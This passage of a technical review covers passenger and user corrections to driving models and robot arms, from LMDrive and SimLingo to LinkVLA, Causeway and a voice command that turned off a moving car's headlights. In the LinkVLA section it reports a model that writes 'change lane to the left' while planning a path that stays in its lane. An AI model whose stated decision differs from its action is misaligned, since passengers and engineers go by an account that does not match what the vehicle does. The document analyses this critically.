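Designers can add a readable output, such as a sentence explaining the vehicle's next move, but they then have to make sure the path agrees with that output.

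### LMDrive in simulation

Shao and colleagues trained LMDrive and ran closed-loop tests of it in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The training data consisted of about 64,000 clips, each 2 to 20 seconds long and labelled with an instruction that matched what a simulated expert driver did.

The main measure, the *driving score*, multiplies the percentage of each route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic offence. On routes longer than 500 metres, the best version completed 46.5% of the distance on average and scored 36.2. On routes under 150 metres, it completed 77.9% and scored 66.5.

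These scores combine obedience with driving skill, so they don't show how many instructions the model followed. A run ended if the car strayed too far from the route, which counted as disobeying the instruction. But a car that followed every instruction and then got stuck behind an obstacle also failed to complete the route.

One of the tests comes close to a spoken correction. When a hazard appeared, the simulator added a warning such as "Watch for walkers up front". With these warnings, the same model drove more safely:

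| Per kilometre | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Collisions with fixed objects | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Red lights run | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The warnings clearly affected the driving, but it is less clear whether the model linked "walkers" to the right people or just drove more carefully after any warning. The simulator also registered each hazard as it happened, whereas a passenger would notice some late and miss others. The car still ran a red light every two kilometres, so it is far from ready for passengers.

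Shao and colleagues also included instructions that the car shouldn't follow, such as "Change to left lane" on a road with only one lane. During testing, these appeared at random about 5% of the time and lasted one or two seconds each. In their illustrated example, the car is in a left-turn-only lane when it is told "Hang a right up front", and the model plans a slower, safe path instead.

The main results don't show separately how often the model refused. The test would also make a slow model look better than it is. If a model takes two seconds to respond to new words, the bad instruction is gone before it can do any harm.

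To teach the model to drop misleading instructions, the researchers labelled each one as completed after about a second. The completion flag therefore has the same value whether the car has followed an instruction or dropped it, so a car that used the flag to tell the passenger "Done" would sometimes be wrong.

### Making the words matter

A model can infer the correct action from a recording without using the instruction, in training as well as in testing. If an expert driver stops at a red light and someone later labels the clip "Stop at the light", the model can learn to stop from the image alone.

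Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) tackled this in *SimLingo* by pairing the same image with several instructions. The researchers, from the self-driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen, took moments from simulated drives and calculated where the car would have gone if it had braked, accelerated, changed lanes or headed for a traffic cone. Other road users moved as they had in the original drive. The researchers gave each path its own instruction. Because the image is the same for every path, the model can identify the right one only from the instruction.

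They call this *Action Dreaming*, because the car never drives these paths, some of which end in a crash.

SimLingo predicts two sets of points. The points in the first are a metre apart along the road and guide the steering. The second gives the car's target position every quarter of a second, which determines its speed. If these positions are 2.5 metres apart, the target speed is 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h.

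In a simulated town kept out of the training data, SimLingo followed 73% of the instructions. A version trained only on the simulator's own navigation commands followed about 25% overall and only 3% of lane-change instructions. (The paper's text gives 28% for this version, but the category scores average 24.5%.) The improvement comes from the difference in training data.

The success criteria were lenient, though. A lane change counted as a success if the end of the predicted path was closer to the requested path than to the original one. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a path that ends 1.8 metres to the side would pass, even though the car would be straddling the line. The test was also open-loop, so the car never had to complete a manoeuvre.

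Renz and colleagues tested driving separately on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes. SimLingo completed 67.3% of the routes without an infraction and had a driving score of 85.1. A version trained without Action Dreaming or the other language tasks completed 64.7% and scored 84.7. These differences are within the normal variation between training runs, so it would be hard to tell from the driving scores alone which model could follow instructions.

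The researchers also changed the navigation command during a few closed-loop drives. When told to turn left on a wide road far from any junction, the car moved into the left-hand lane and stayed there, as a sensible driver would. When told to turn right at a junction with no road to the right, it wavered slightly and went straight on. The question "Why is there a tree on the right side?" didn't make it turn right. It couldn't make a U-turn, which wasn't in its training data. These examples are hand-picked, but the tree question is the kind of sentence that would mislead a keyword system.

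SimLingo's prompt also includes a switch that, when on, tells the model to obey every instruction, even one to hit something. When the switch is off, the model should reject unsafe instructions. The 73% comes from tests with the switch on, so it measures how well the model follows instructions, not how well it recognizes unsafe ones. In a real car, the manufacturer would need to prevent passengers from changing the switch.

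### Passenger-style instructions on real roads

SimLingo drove on simulated roads, while Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues used recordings of real drives in Boston and Singapore, with instructions from a dataset called doScenes. Their driving model was OpenEMMA, an open-source system built around a general vision-language model, here a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA.

OpenEMMA receives images from the front camera and the car's recent motion. It first describes the scene, lists a few important road users, and states the car's likely intention. It then predicts ten pairs of numbers, each giving the car's speed and how sharply its path bends, and adds these up to get a path. The researchers put the passenger's instruction into the prompt and told the model to follow it unless doing so was unsafe. They didn't train the model on such instructions.

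They compared the predicted paths with and without instructions on 849 scenes. The measure was *average displacement error* (ADE), the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions:

ADE = (1/*T*) × (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*_T)

Here *T* is the number of points, and *d*ₜ is the distance between the predicted and the real position at point *t*. A path that is off by 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres at four successive points has an ADE of 2.5 metres.

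Many scenes had instructions from several people, so the researchers reported the best, average and worst phrasing for each scene:

| Average displacement error (m) | All 849 scenes | Without the most extreme errors |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6,201 | 2.879 |
| Best phrasing | 10.0 | 2.732 |
| Average phrasing | 78.5 | 2.929 |
| Worst phrasing | 151.4 | 3.11 |

In the headline result, instructions reduced the average error by 98.7%, from 6,201 metres to 78.5. The 6,201-metre average comes from about twenty scenes in which the model predicted points far outside the area, since no ordinary driving mistake puts a car six kilometres off course within seconds. If the other scenes averaged 2.9 metres, those twenty or so must have been off by about 250 kilometres each.

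Many of these failures occurred in scenes where the car should have stayed still, such as at a red light. An instruction to wait for green made them less common, but a few lines of ordinary software could also reject a path that takes a car 250 kilometres in a few seconds.

Without these scenes, an instruction with average phrasing made the predicted path about 2% worse. The best phrasing improved it by 5.1%, and the worst made it 8% worse.

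Even the 5.1% is probably too favorable. Identifying the best phrasing required comparing the results with the recorded drive, which a car can't do in advance. The model can also give different outputs for the same prompt, so running it several times and keeping the best result will lower the error even if the wording makes no difference.

### Short instructions did worst

The length of the instruction also made a difference. These figures again leave out the extreme errors:

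| Words in the instruction | ADE without it (m) | ADE with it (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.001 | 3.323 | +10.7% |
| 5–8 | 3.002 | 3.076 | +2.5% |
| 9–12 | 2.916 | 2.887 | −1.0% |
| 13–18 | 2.925 | 2.902 | −0.8% |
| 19 or more | 2.795 | 2.784 | −0.4% |

This is a problem for urgent corrections, which are nearly always short. People say "Stop here" or "Not this one" because they have no time for more. At two words a second, the pace of "Turn right here" in the earlier example, a ten-word instruction takes five seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres. On these figures, the short instructions a passenger has time to give made the path worse, and longer ones improved it only very slightly.

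Short instructions may do worse because they are less likely to mention an object, rather than because of their length. Instructions that mentioned no object, such as "Go straight", raised the error from 3.014 to 3.397 metres, while those that mentioned something moving, such as "Follow the yellow car", lowered it from 2.830 to 2.764. The study doesn't separate the effect of length from that of mentioning an object. If the missing object is the problem, "Follow that van" might work better than its length suggests.

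In some scenes, spoken instructions improved the predicted path a lot. One path continued towards people on a crossing when the model had no instruction, but stopped when the model was told to pull up at the right-hand kerb just before the crossing. In another scene, the model no longer predicted a left turn into oncoming traffic once it was told to go straight when the light turned green.

Even so, none of these instructions was a correction. The people who wrote them watched the recording and wrote what they would have told a taxi driver to make the car move that way, so the instruction always described what the driver went on to do. A passenger making a correction wants the car to do something different from what it is doing, and a recording can't show the path it should have taken instead.

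The error measure has a similar weakness. Suppose the recorded driver waits two seconds and then turns right at 18 km/h. A model that makes the same turn without waiting is about 10 metres ahead for most of the path and scores badly, although it followed the instruction. A model that waits and then goes straight on may score better. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't show that the model understood or followed an instruction, and they recommend closed-loop tests.

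The study also notes that the system always produces a path, even when an instruction is unsafe or impossible. It takes about 20 minutes per clip, which is far too slow for use in a car. Newer models, or ones trained on instructions like these, may do much better. The study is best read as a test of adding a passenger's words to an existing driving model's prompt, which usually has little effect.

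### When the words and the path disagree

A vision-language-action (VLA) model can state the correct decision but plan a path that doesn't match it. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs "change lane to the left" along with a path that stays in the lane. A passenger who saw that decision on a screen would expect the car to change lanes and might not correct it in time.

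Several of these researchers work at Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker whose cars already accept some spoken driving commands. Their model, LinkVLA, has two features meant to prevent the mismatch.

The first is a shared vocabulary for words and places. The researchers divide the area in front of the car into 5,656 cells and add a token for each cell to the tokens for ordinary words. A path is then a string of tokens, like a sentence. The cells are about 2 centimetres across next to the car, a metre at 10 metres away and 5 metres at 50 metres away, so the nearest part of the path is the most precise.

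The second is an extra training exercise. Normally, the model gets an image and an instruction and has to predict the path. In this exercise, it gets the image and the path and has to produce the instruction. A model that did not distinguish "left" from "right" would fail at this, even on a road where the image alone was enough to predict the correct path.

Wang and colleagues tested LinkVLA on the Action Dreaming instructions and compared it with a baseline that has SimLingo's driving scores:

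| Instruction | Baseline | LinkVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 81.4% | 96.5% |
| Slow down | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| Reach a target speed | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Change lane | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| Drive towards an object | 74.7% | 91.4% |
| Stop | 60.9% | 97.3% |
| Average | 70.1% | 87.2% |

Most of the improvements are large, but the model still failed about a third of the requests to slow down. This is worrying because slowing down is one of the most common requests from nervous passengers, and usually one of the safest to grant. Some of the failures may be paths on which the car slowed, but not enough to pass the test.

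The test is still open-loop and compares the path with the passenger's instruction. It doesn't measure how often the path differs from the model's own written explanation, as happened in the lane-change example.

LinkVLA also drives better than SimLingo in closed-loop tests. It scored 91.0 on Bench2Drive, against SimLingo's 85.1, and completed 74.5% of the routes without an infraction. But a higher driving score doesn't always mean that a model follows instructions better. When the researchers added a faster way of generating paths during development, the driving score rose slightly, from 89.6 to 89.9, while success at slowing down on request fell from 65.2% to 55.9%.

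LinkVLA's faster method predicts where the path ends, draws a straight line to that point, and adjusts all the points on the line at once. This reduced the time per path from 361 to 48 milliseconds. The 48 milliseconds don't include the time LinkVLA takes to write the explanation it normally produces before each path.

### Matching the specialists

Carmakers have had good reason to leave language out of the driving model, because planners that go straight from images to a path have often produced better paths than VLAs. In *MindVLA-U1*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), also working with Li Auto, wanted to show that a model can keep its language ability and still plan as well as a specialized planner.

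They tested it on recordings from Waymo's cars that feature rare and difficult situations. Human raters had scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. If the model's path is close enough to one of these, it gets that path's score. If it isn't, the score falls with distance, but never below 4. On the validation recordings, the results were:

| System | Rater score |
|---|---|
| RAP-DINO, a specialised planner without language | 7.91 |
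| MindVLA-U1 | 7.83 |
| MindVLA-U1 with a predicted intention | 7.92 |
| MindVLA-U1 after further training on the rater score | 8.20 |
| The recorded human driver | 8.13 |

So a VLA can match a specialised planner and, on this measure, beat the human driver. But the last step of training rewarded the model for the rater score itself, and during that step its average distance from the recorded path after three seconds of prediction rose from 0.92 to 1.01 metres. The model learned to produce paths that raters prefer, which may or may not be safer. The evaluation was also entirely open-loop.

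The language part affects the path through an *intention*. The model predicts one of three words (left, right or straight), and the software uses the word to steer the path. The path itself starts as random noise, which the model refines in two steps. At each step, it calculates one adjustment *v* that takes the intention into account and another, *v*₀, that ignores it. The software then combines them:

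adjustment = *v*₀ + *s* × (*v* − *v*₀)

The number *s* sets how strongly the intention affects the adjustment. Suppose the adjustment without an intention leaves a point where it is, and the adjustment for "left" moves it one metre to the left. The point then moves one metre with *s* = 1 and two metres with *s* = 2.

Engineers can read this, and software could compare the word "left" with the map before the car turns, which it can't do with LMDrive's vectors. But with only three words available, "Drop me past the lights" and "keep going until the church" would both become "straight", and the stopping place would be lost.

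The model also predicts the intention from its own view of the scene, and Huang, Zhu and colleagues leave steering by free-form sentences for future work. In one illustration, they tried 20 intentions on the same scene, including reversing and making a U-turn. The paths went in the expected directions, although the model didn't execute rare manoeuvres properly. This suggests that a passenger's request could steer the path if something translated it into an intention first, but the illustration covers only one scene and doesn't test whether the vehicle would obey a passenger.

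The rater score doesn't measure whether the model obeys instructions. It was 7.83 when the researchers gave the model the correct intention instead of having it predict one, and the same with no intention.

Fluent language does not indicate good driving either. The researchers trained one version from a language model that had not been tuned to follow instructions. Its answers to questions about the scene were much worse, scoring 0.12 instead of 0.27 on a standard measure of text similarity, but its driving score hardly changed (7.91 against 7.94). A car that can discuss the traffic intelligently may drive no better than one that can't, though a passenger could easily assume that it does.

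### XPeng's case for removing the language step

Generating text before planning also adds delay. When MindVLA-U1 answered a question about the scene before planning, it took about 2.6 seconds on a data-centre processor, and 94% of that time was spent generating the answer. A car at 50 km/h travels 36 metres in 2.6 seconds. When the model planned the path without answering a question first, it took 0.1 seconds, and its rater score fell only from 7.83 to 7.74.

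The Chinese carmaker XPeng bases its design on this kind of argument. It argues that older VLAs translate visual input into language and then into driving. Its current system, VLA 2.0, removes the language step. XPeng calls the design "Vision–Implicit Token–Action" (Keran, 2025, *XPENG Unveils VLA 2.0 Self-Driving System With Volkswagen As First Global Partner*). An implicit token is presumably a vector that represents something in the scene without corresponding to any word.

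*Xpeng outlines AI-powered VLA 2.0 intelligent driving architecture* (Leggett, 2026) reports that XPeng claims three benefits: faster responses, less lost information and more human-like driving. Faster responses are easy to believe, given MindVLA-U1's timings. Less lost information is also plausible, because "Slow down for the cyclist" doesn't specify how much to slow down or how much room to leave, and a planner that works only from that sentence has lost those details.

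Some independent evidence supports the view that written reasoning adds little. SimLingo normally writes a short explanation before it predicts a path. When Renz and colleagues turned this off, its driving score fell from 85.1 to 84.4, a difference too small to mean much.

But these arguments are about driving quality, and don't show that a car without a language step would follow a passenger's instructions as well, let alone better. Removing the step also removes a record that engineers could examine after a mistake. LinkVLA's example of a left lane change that never happened suggests that the record isn't always accurate, but even an inaccurate record shows engineers that something went wrong.

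XPeng's second-generation VLA is a single model that still combines visual, linguistic and motion data but no longer uses a language model as a translator in between, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. In August 2026, the company announced an addition called Master Agent. It lets drivers tell the car to pull over or park nearby, according to Wu Xin (吴昕, 2026), in *小鹏第二代VLA大模型迎来首次重大升级*. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), in *小鹏汽车* (2026), describes Master Agent as a combination of the driving VLA and a vision-language model. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the full rollout of the new version began on 22 September.

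This arrangement suits spoken corrections because a passenger needs the car to accept language, but doesn't need it to put every bend into words. If Master Agent passes on a named manoeuvre such as "pull over", ordinary software can check the request before the driving model receives it, much as in the Munich system, but if it passes on only vectors, nobody can check the request until it has become a path.

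## Spoken corrections to robots in the middle of a task

Most direct experiments on correcting robots in the middle of a task use robot arms, usually at a table, because researchers can correct the arm and observe its response. For example, a researcher can let an arm reach for the wrong cup, tell it to take the other one, then put the cups back and repeat the test. A recording of a drive can't show how a car should have responded to a correction, because nobody corrected the driver.

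Three older systems show the main ways a sentence can redirect a movement that has already begun. The sentence can change the planner's objective, what a person's joystick does, or which instruction a second model is carrying out.

### Changing what the planner aims for

Many robots plan by giving each position a *cost* and choosing the movement with the lowest total. Suppose an arm has to reach a mug behind a cereal box, and the cost is the straight-line distance from its hand to the mug. The arm may get stuck at the box, because going around it would first move the hand further from the mug.

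Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, let a person fix this with a sentence:

1. The planner starts with two costs added together. One is for the task, such as the distance to the mug, and the other is for collisions and the limits of the arm's joints.
2. The person gives a correction, such as "go to the left of the bottle".
3. A neural network takes the sentence, an image from above and the position of the hand. It produces a map of new costs, and a *mask* that marks where on the map they apply.
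4. If the mask covers the whole map, the software treats the sentence as a constraint, such as "go slower" or "stay away from the bottle". It adds the new cost to the others and keeps it there.
5. If the mask covers only a path, the software treats the sentence as a temporary subgoal. It switches the task cost off until the hand has nearly reached the end of the path, then switches it back on.

In simulation, the planner failed on 6.4% of problems. One correction fixed 81% of these failures, and a second raised that to 93%. Overall success rose from 94% to 99%.

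In those tests the planner already had the coordinates of the final goal. When it had only the sentence, it succeeded on 69% of the problems that it could solve with coordinates. Results varied a lot with the type of instruction. Changes of speed always worked and "stay away" worked 95% of the time, and speed and distance are what a nervous passenger is most likely to want to change. "Left of" worked 45% of the time and "behind" only 20%.

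The training scenes contained only two objects, drawn from a set of four. A real robot arm succeeded with 17 of 20 new wordings, but with only 4 of 10 new objects. When a scene had two objects of the same kind, the network drew a path to each, so it would have the same trouble with several grey cars.

A car's planner could use costs in much the same way, and its collision cost would still apply after a correction. But adding costs lets one outweigh another. If hitting the box adds 100 to a route's cost and the new map lowers that route's cost by 150, the planner will choose to hit the box. A car would need collision limits that no spoken correction can override. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 review, describes later work in which a sentence updates the robot's safety constraints and a controller keeps the robot within them.

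### Changing what the joystick does

*No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) describes LILAC, a system in which a person moves a robot arm with a joystick and speech changes what the joystick controls. This Stanford group is not the one behind Talk2Drive.

A joystick has two axes, but a robot's hand can move in three directions and rotate in three more. At each moment, LILAC calculates

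movement = *z*₁*b*₁ + *z*₂*b*₂

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are how far the person pushes along each axis. *b*₁ and *b*₂ are lists of six numbers, three for position and three for rotation, and the latest sentence helps to set them. After "Pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing down brings the hand to the book. If the book reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the person says "tilt down a little bit", and pushing left now tilts the hand. Pressing a button cancels the correction and restores the previous controls.

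Twelve people tested LILAC against the same kind of joystick control without corrections and against a robot that worked alone, using desk tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. Each person did three of the five tasks twice with each method, for 72 attempts per method. Grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task all succeeded more often with LILAC than with either alternative, and the differences were statistically significant.

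LILAC interprets each sentence by itself, so it can't handle "undo that" or "no, the other way". When people said "rotate", some meant from their own point of view and others meant from the robot's. A few people hardly used the main instruction and did nearly everything through corrections, one axis at a time.

If the person lets go of the joystick, *z*₁ and *z*₂ become zero and the arm stops, however badly the software has misinterpreted the sentence. A taxi passenger has no control that stops the car when released.

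### Overriding one model with speech

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, divide the work between two models. Every four seconds, a high-level model looks at the camera images and issues a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag". A low-level model turns the instruction and the images into movements of two arms. A person can step in like this:

1. The person says "stop", then gives a correction, such as "move a bit to the left".
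2. The correction temporarily replaces the high-level model's instruction, and the low-level model carries it out.
3. The high-level model resumes.
4. The software saves the correction along with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for the person's reaction time.
5. The researchers later retrain the high-level model on these examples, so that it learns to issue similar corrections itself. They leave the low-level model as it is.

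They ran 20 trials for each result. Each task had several stages, such as packing one, two and then three items, and the gains below are ranges across those stages:

| Task | Success on the full task before corrections | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, with nobody helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack three items into a bag | 0% | 25–50 points | 20–45 points |
| Make trail mix from three ingredients | 20% | 30–45 points | 15–20 points |
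| Clean a plate | 60% | 15–25 points | 15–25 points |

The paper's conclusion gives the overall improvement as 20%. This must mean percentage points, because the robot never packed all three items before the corrections, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. The introduction's "real-time improvement from 15% to 50%" is also easy to misread. It refers to the smallest and largest gains in the table, not to success rates before and after.

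With 20 trials, a 20-point gain is only four more successes, and a rise from 12 to 16 could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.3 by Fisher's exact test). The fact that success rose at every stage of all three tasks is more convincing.

The robot often failed even when a person corrected it, because the low-level model couldn't carry out every instruction well. A correction helps only if the robot has the skill to follow it.

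### Learning from a correction

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents OLAF, which retrains the model that moves the arm rather than the high-level model that issues instructions. The user presses a stop button and types what the robot should have done. GPT-4 picks a better movement from a short list, and the software substitutes it for the movements recorded just before the stop. On a real arm, with 34 trials per task, successes rose from 12 to 25 on one task and from 18 to 24 on another. Both versions of the model compared here also learned from a person steering the arm out of trouble, so the substituted movements probably account for the difference.

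A robot can also reuse a correction without retraining. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a failed attempt and writes a correction such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds this adjustment to the arm's movements on later attempts.

The researchers moved the base of a real arm, which made it miss objects it had previously picked up. In each of two tests with familiar objects, the corrections raised its successes from 10 to 30 out of 30. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24. Successes at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at 0 out of 30, because the robot failed to follow a plan with several steps. In simulation, less than a quarter of the failing instructions were of a kind that a push could fix. In most of the others, the robot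 went for the wrong object.

Reusing a correction can also do harm. In a simulated task with a microwave, the arm succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts without help. Applying the same push to all 50 turned 5 of the 9 failures into successes but made 8 of the 41 successes fail, leaving 38 successes. Detecting this harm requires testing a saved correction on attempts that were already going well.

*A Few Words Go a Long Way*, also from 2026, describes a system that saves corrections such as "grasp the cup from the top" in a skill file and rebuilds the robot's program from that file. Engineers can presumably inspect or delete entries in the file, which is much harder to do with a correction trained into a model's weights.

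### Robots that accept interruptions

Newer systems still use one model to choose the next step and another to move the robot, but they respond to a much wider range of remarks. In *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model chooses the next step. It gives the other model a new instruction every second, and immediately when the user speaks. If the robot is clearing a table and picks up a bowl to throw it away, the user can say "that's not trash", and the robot puts it back.

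Few recordings contain remarks like this, so the researchers used another model to generate them. The model took a recorded movement as input and generated something a user might have said to cause it.

The researchers tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials of each method on each task. The evaluator didn't know which system was running. On average, the instructions chosen by Hi Robot's high-level model were over 40% more accurate than GPT-4o's. One of GPT-4o's instructions was "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4o is an old model, so the comparison is out of date.

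Without a high-level model, the low-level VLA didn't react to remarks made during the task, but it performed almost flawlessly when a human expert chose its instructions. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from the high-level model choosing the wrong next step, whereas in *Yell At Your Robot* the low-level model was the main limit.

*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs two copies of a model on a humanoid robot. One controls the current task while the other listens. If the user asks a question, the listening copy answers and the work continues. If the user says "stop", the listening copy halts the robot. If the user asks for a different task, the listening copy halts the robot, returns it to its starting pose by reversing its recorded movements, and takes over.

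The robot stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials and switched tasks in 28 of 30. In the two failures, the model answered the new instruction aloud but didn't act on it. Thirty successes out of 30 are encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. They also don't show how quickly the robot stopped. Its spoken replies took 2.26 seconds on average.

In a separate test of its responses, the model never produced the stop command correctly before the researchers trained it on examples, and always did afterwards.

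### Changing the task halfway through

Stopping the old task is often easier than starting the new one. A VLA that reliably presses a button from its usual starting position may fail if it is told to press the button when its hand is just above a bowl, because its training examples of that task didn't start there.

*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed a robot arm's instruction at different times and measured the effect on its movement. As the arm neared an object, a new instruction had 10 to 100 times less effect than at the start of the approach. The model registered the new words, but the arm's movement hardly changed.

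Their solution brings the arm back to a position from which it can do the new task:

1. From recorded examples of the new task, the software selects a position of the hand from which the model normally succeeds.
2. It calculates which change to the model's internal numbers would move the hand towards that position.
3. It applies the change until the hand gets there, first opening the hand if it is holding the wrong object.
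4. It stops interfering, and the model carries out the new task.

On a real arm, the researchers tried seven changes of task, five times each:

| When the new instruction came | New instruction alone | With Causeway |
|---|---|---|
| During the approach | 15 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Just before the grasp | 5 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| After the first task was finished | 6 of 35 | 29 of 35 |

In simulation, three VLAs succeeded in 26%, 3% and 10% of trials when given only the new instruction, and in 62%, 65% and 48% with Causeway. All three almost always succeeded at the same tasks from a normal start.

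*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method. Claude Opus 5.5 watches the robot and compares its actions with the user's request. If the robot is doing the wrong task, Claude writes a new instruction, and the robot reverses its past movements with its hand open before starting again. In simulation, when the robot had already begun the wrong task, a corrected instruction alone succeeded in only 7% of trials. With the reversal, the robot completed 91% to 100% of requests that it had misheard or that the user had changed.

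In the mishearing tests, Claude had the user's true request, and only the model moving the arm had the wrong one. These results therefore show that a robot can recover from a mishearing once something has detected it, but not that it could detect one from the sound of the user's voice.

Ordinary robot tests don't reveal this problem. *Imagining Recovery*, another 2026 paper, points out that they give the robot one instruction per attempt and set each task in its own scene, so a new instruction given halfway may not apply to the scene the robot is in. The paper introduces a test called LangSwitch, in which all five tasks can be done at the same simulated table, so only the instruction changes.

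### General models that control robots

General-purpose language models can now control a robot body themselves. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

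These figures measure how often a robot finishes an assigned task. Neither shows what would happen if a worker said "not that one" while the robot was reaching for a part.

Speed is another obstacle for a general model that receives corrections. Zhang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control a simulated arm whose movements were slightly off course. The model succeeded in 78% of attempts when the error was always the same and 84% when it varied between attempts, but a successful attempt typically took 2.1 minutes. When Claude Opus 5.5 only gave guidance and a faster model moved the arm, the success rates were 87% and 84%, and a successful attempt typically took 55 seconds. This is a good reason to have the general model interpret the correction and a faster system control the movement.

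### From an arm to a car

Most of these methods depend on being able to pause. *Vision-Language-Policy Model for Dynamic Robot Task Planning* (2025) describes a robot that stops when it gets a new instruction, looks up what it has done so far, and makes a new plan. This is sensible at a table, but a car in traffic often can't do the same:

| What the robot does | The same step in a car at 50 km/h |
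|---|---|
| Holds still for about 8 seconds while Claude responds (RoboThink) | The car travels 111 metres |
| Reverses its recent movements (RoboThink, VITA-E) | The car backs towards the traffic behind it |
| Moves to a position that suits the new task (Causeway) | The car has to find a gap and return to its lane |
| Tries again after a missed grasp | The car has passed the turning |

The car would take 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop if it braked at 3 m/s², and it might then be standing in a live lane.

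People also take one to two seconds to notice a mistake, according to Liu and colleagues, who built OLAF. At 50 km/h, that adds 14 to 28 metres to the 74 metres a passenger needs for "turn right here", bringing the total to about 88 to 102 metres.

Acting early is also safer for a robot arm than for a car. *Premover* (Park, Jeong and Gong, 2026) cut the average time per task from 60.5 to 49.7 seconds by having an arm start moving before the speaker had finished. If the rest of the sentence changes the meaning, the arm has probably moved only a little way in the wrong direction, whereas a car could already be in the junction.

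Retries make a robot arm look more reliable than a car with the same success rate per attempt. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time and failures are independent, an arm that can try three times succeeds 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³). A car gets one attempt at a particular gap in the traffic. Mistakes in rerouting are easier to recover from, since a car that misses a turning can usually take another route and arrive a few minutes later.

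Some of these ideas carry over to cars. Listening can run separately from driving, as in VITA-E, so that the car can hear "stop" during a manoeuvre. The car may also need to get back to a situation where it can follow a new instruction. If it has half pulled in when the passenger says "Not here, drop me past the lights", it must first rejoin the traffic. Causeway uses only the arm's position to calculate its return, so a car's driving system would need to plan this step around other road users.

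Researchers could also run these tests on self-driving cars in simulation, giving a car the same correction before it signals, while it is braking, and after its front wheels cross the lane line. Renz and colleagues changed the command during only a few hand-picked drives with SimLingo, which isn't enough to show at what point in a maneuver a new instruction stops working.

Learning from passengers needs more caution than learning from someone training a robot arm. If a passenger says "go round it" and the car gets past a parked van safely, the recording looks like a good example even if an oncoming car had to brake. Retraining a whole fleet on such recordings could spread the mistake to cars whose passengers never gave that instruction.

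## Deciding whether to carry out an instruction

On 25 February 2026, a driver on a dark highway in China asked a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, to turn off its reading lights. The car turned off its headlights too and soon hit the guardrail. The date comes from Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026). Ismail (2026) points out in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* that the evidence is unusually good for a story of this kind, because there is dashcam video and a company executive confirmed what happened. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported no injuries.

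The car carried out a spoken instruction that it should have refused, and three separate faults contributed. None of them was in self-driving software, because a person was driving.

First, according to Internet Info Agency, the software misinterpreted "turn off all reading lights" as "turn off all vehicle lights". The two sentences differ by one word, and any system that accepts ordinary speech will sometimes make mistakes like this.

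The second was that nothing checked the state of the vehicle. The car's own sensors could have detected that it was moving fast in the dark. With such a check, the misinterpretation would have led only to a puzzling refusal.

The third was that the driver could not quickly turn the lights back on. When the driver asked for the headlights again, the assistant replied that the "operation could not be completed", according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. Even a working voice command would have been slow. If saying the sentence takes 1.5 seconds and translating it takes 1.7, as in the earlier examples, a car at 100 km/h travels 89 metres without lights. In Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026), some owners said they knew to pull and hold the high-beam lever, but a driver who has never heard of this workaround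 is unlikely to discover it in the dark.

The next day, Lynk & Co's Mu Jun apologised and announced a software update, which the company sent to the cars over the air. While the car is moving, drivers can now switch off the headlights only by hand, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026). This deals with the second fault. The software may still confuse reading lights with headlights, but the headlights will stay on when it does.

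### The same command in other cars

Owners of other cars soon tried similar commands. Internet Info Agency collected the results, along with replies from the companies' customer service:

| Car | What happened, or what the company's rule is |
|---|---|
| Zeekr | "Turn off all lights" switched off the headlights while driving, although customer service said this worked only in Park |
| Deepal S05 | The same command switched off the exterior lights at once |
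| Tesla | The car tells the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | The voice command works only in Park |
| XPeng | The voice command works only as a shortcut that the owner has set up |

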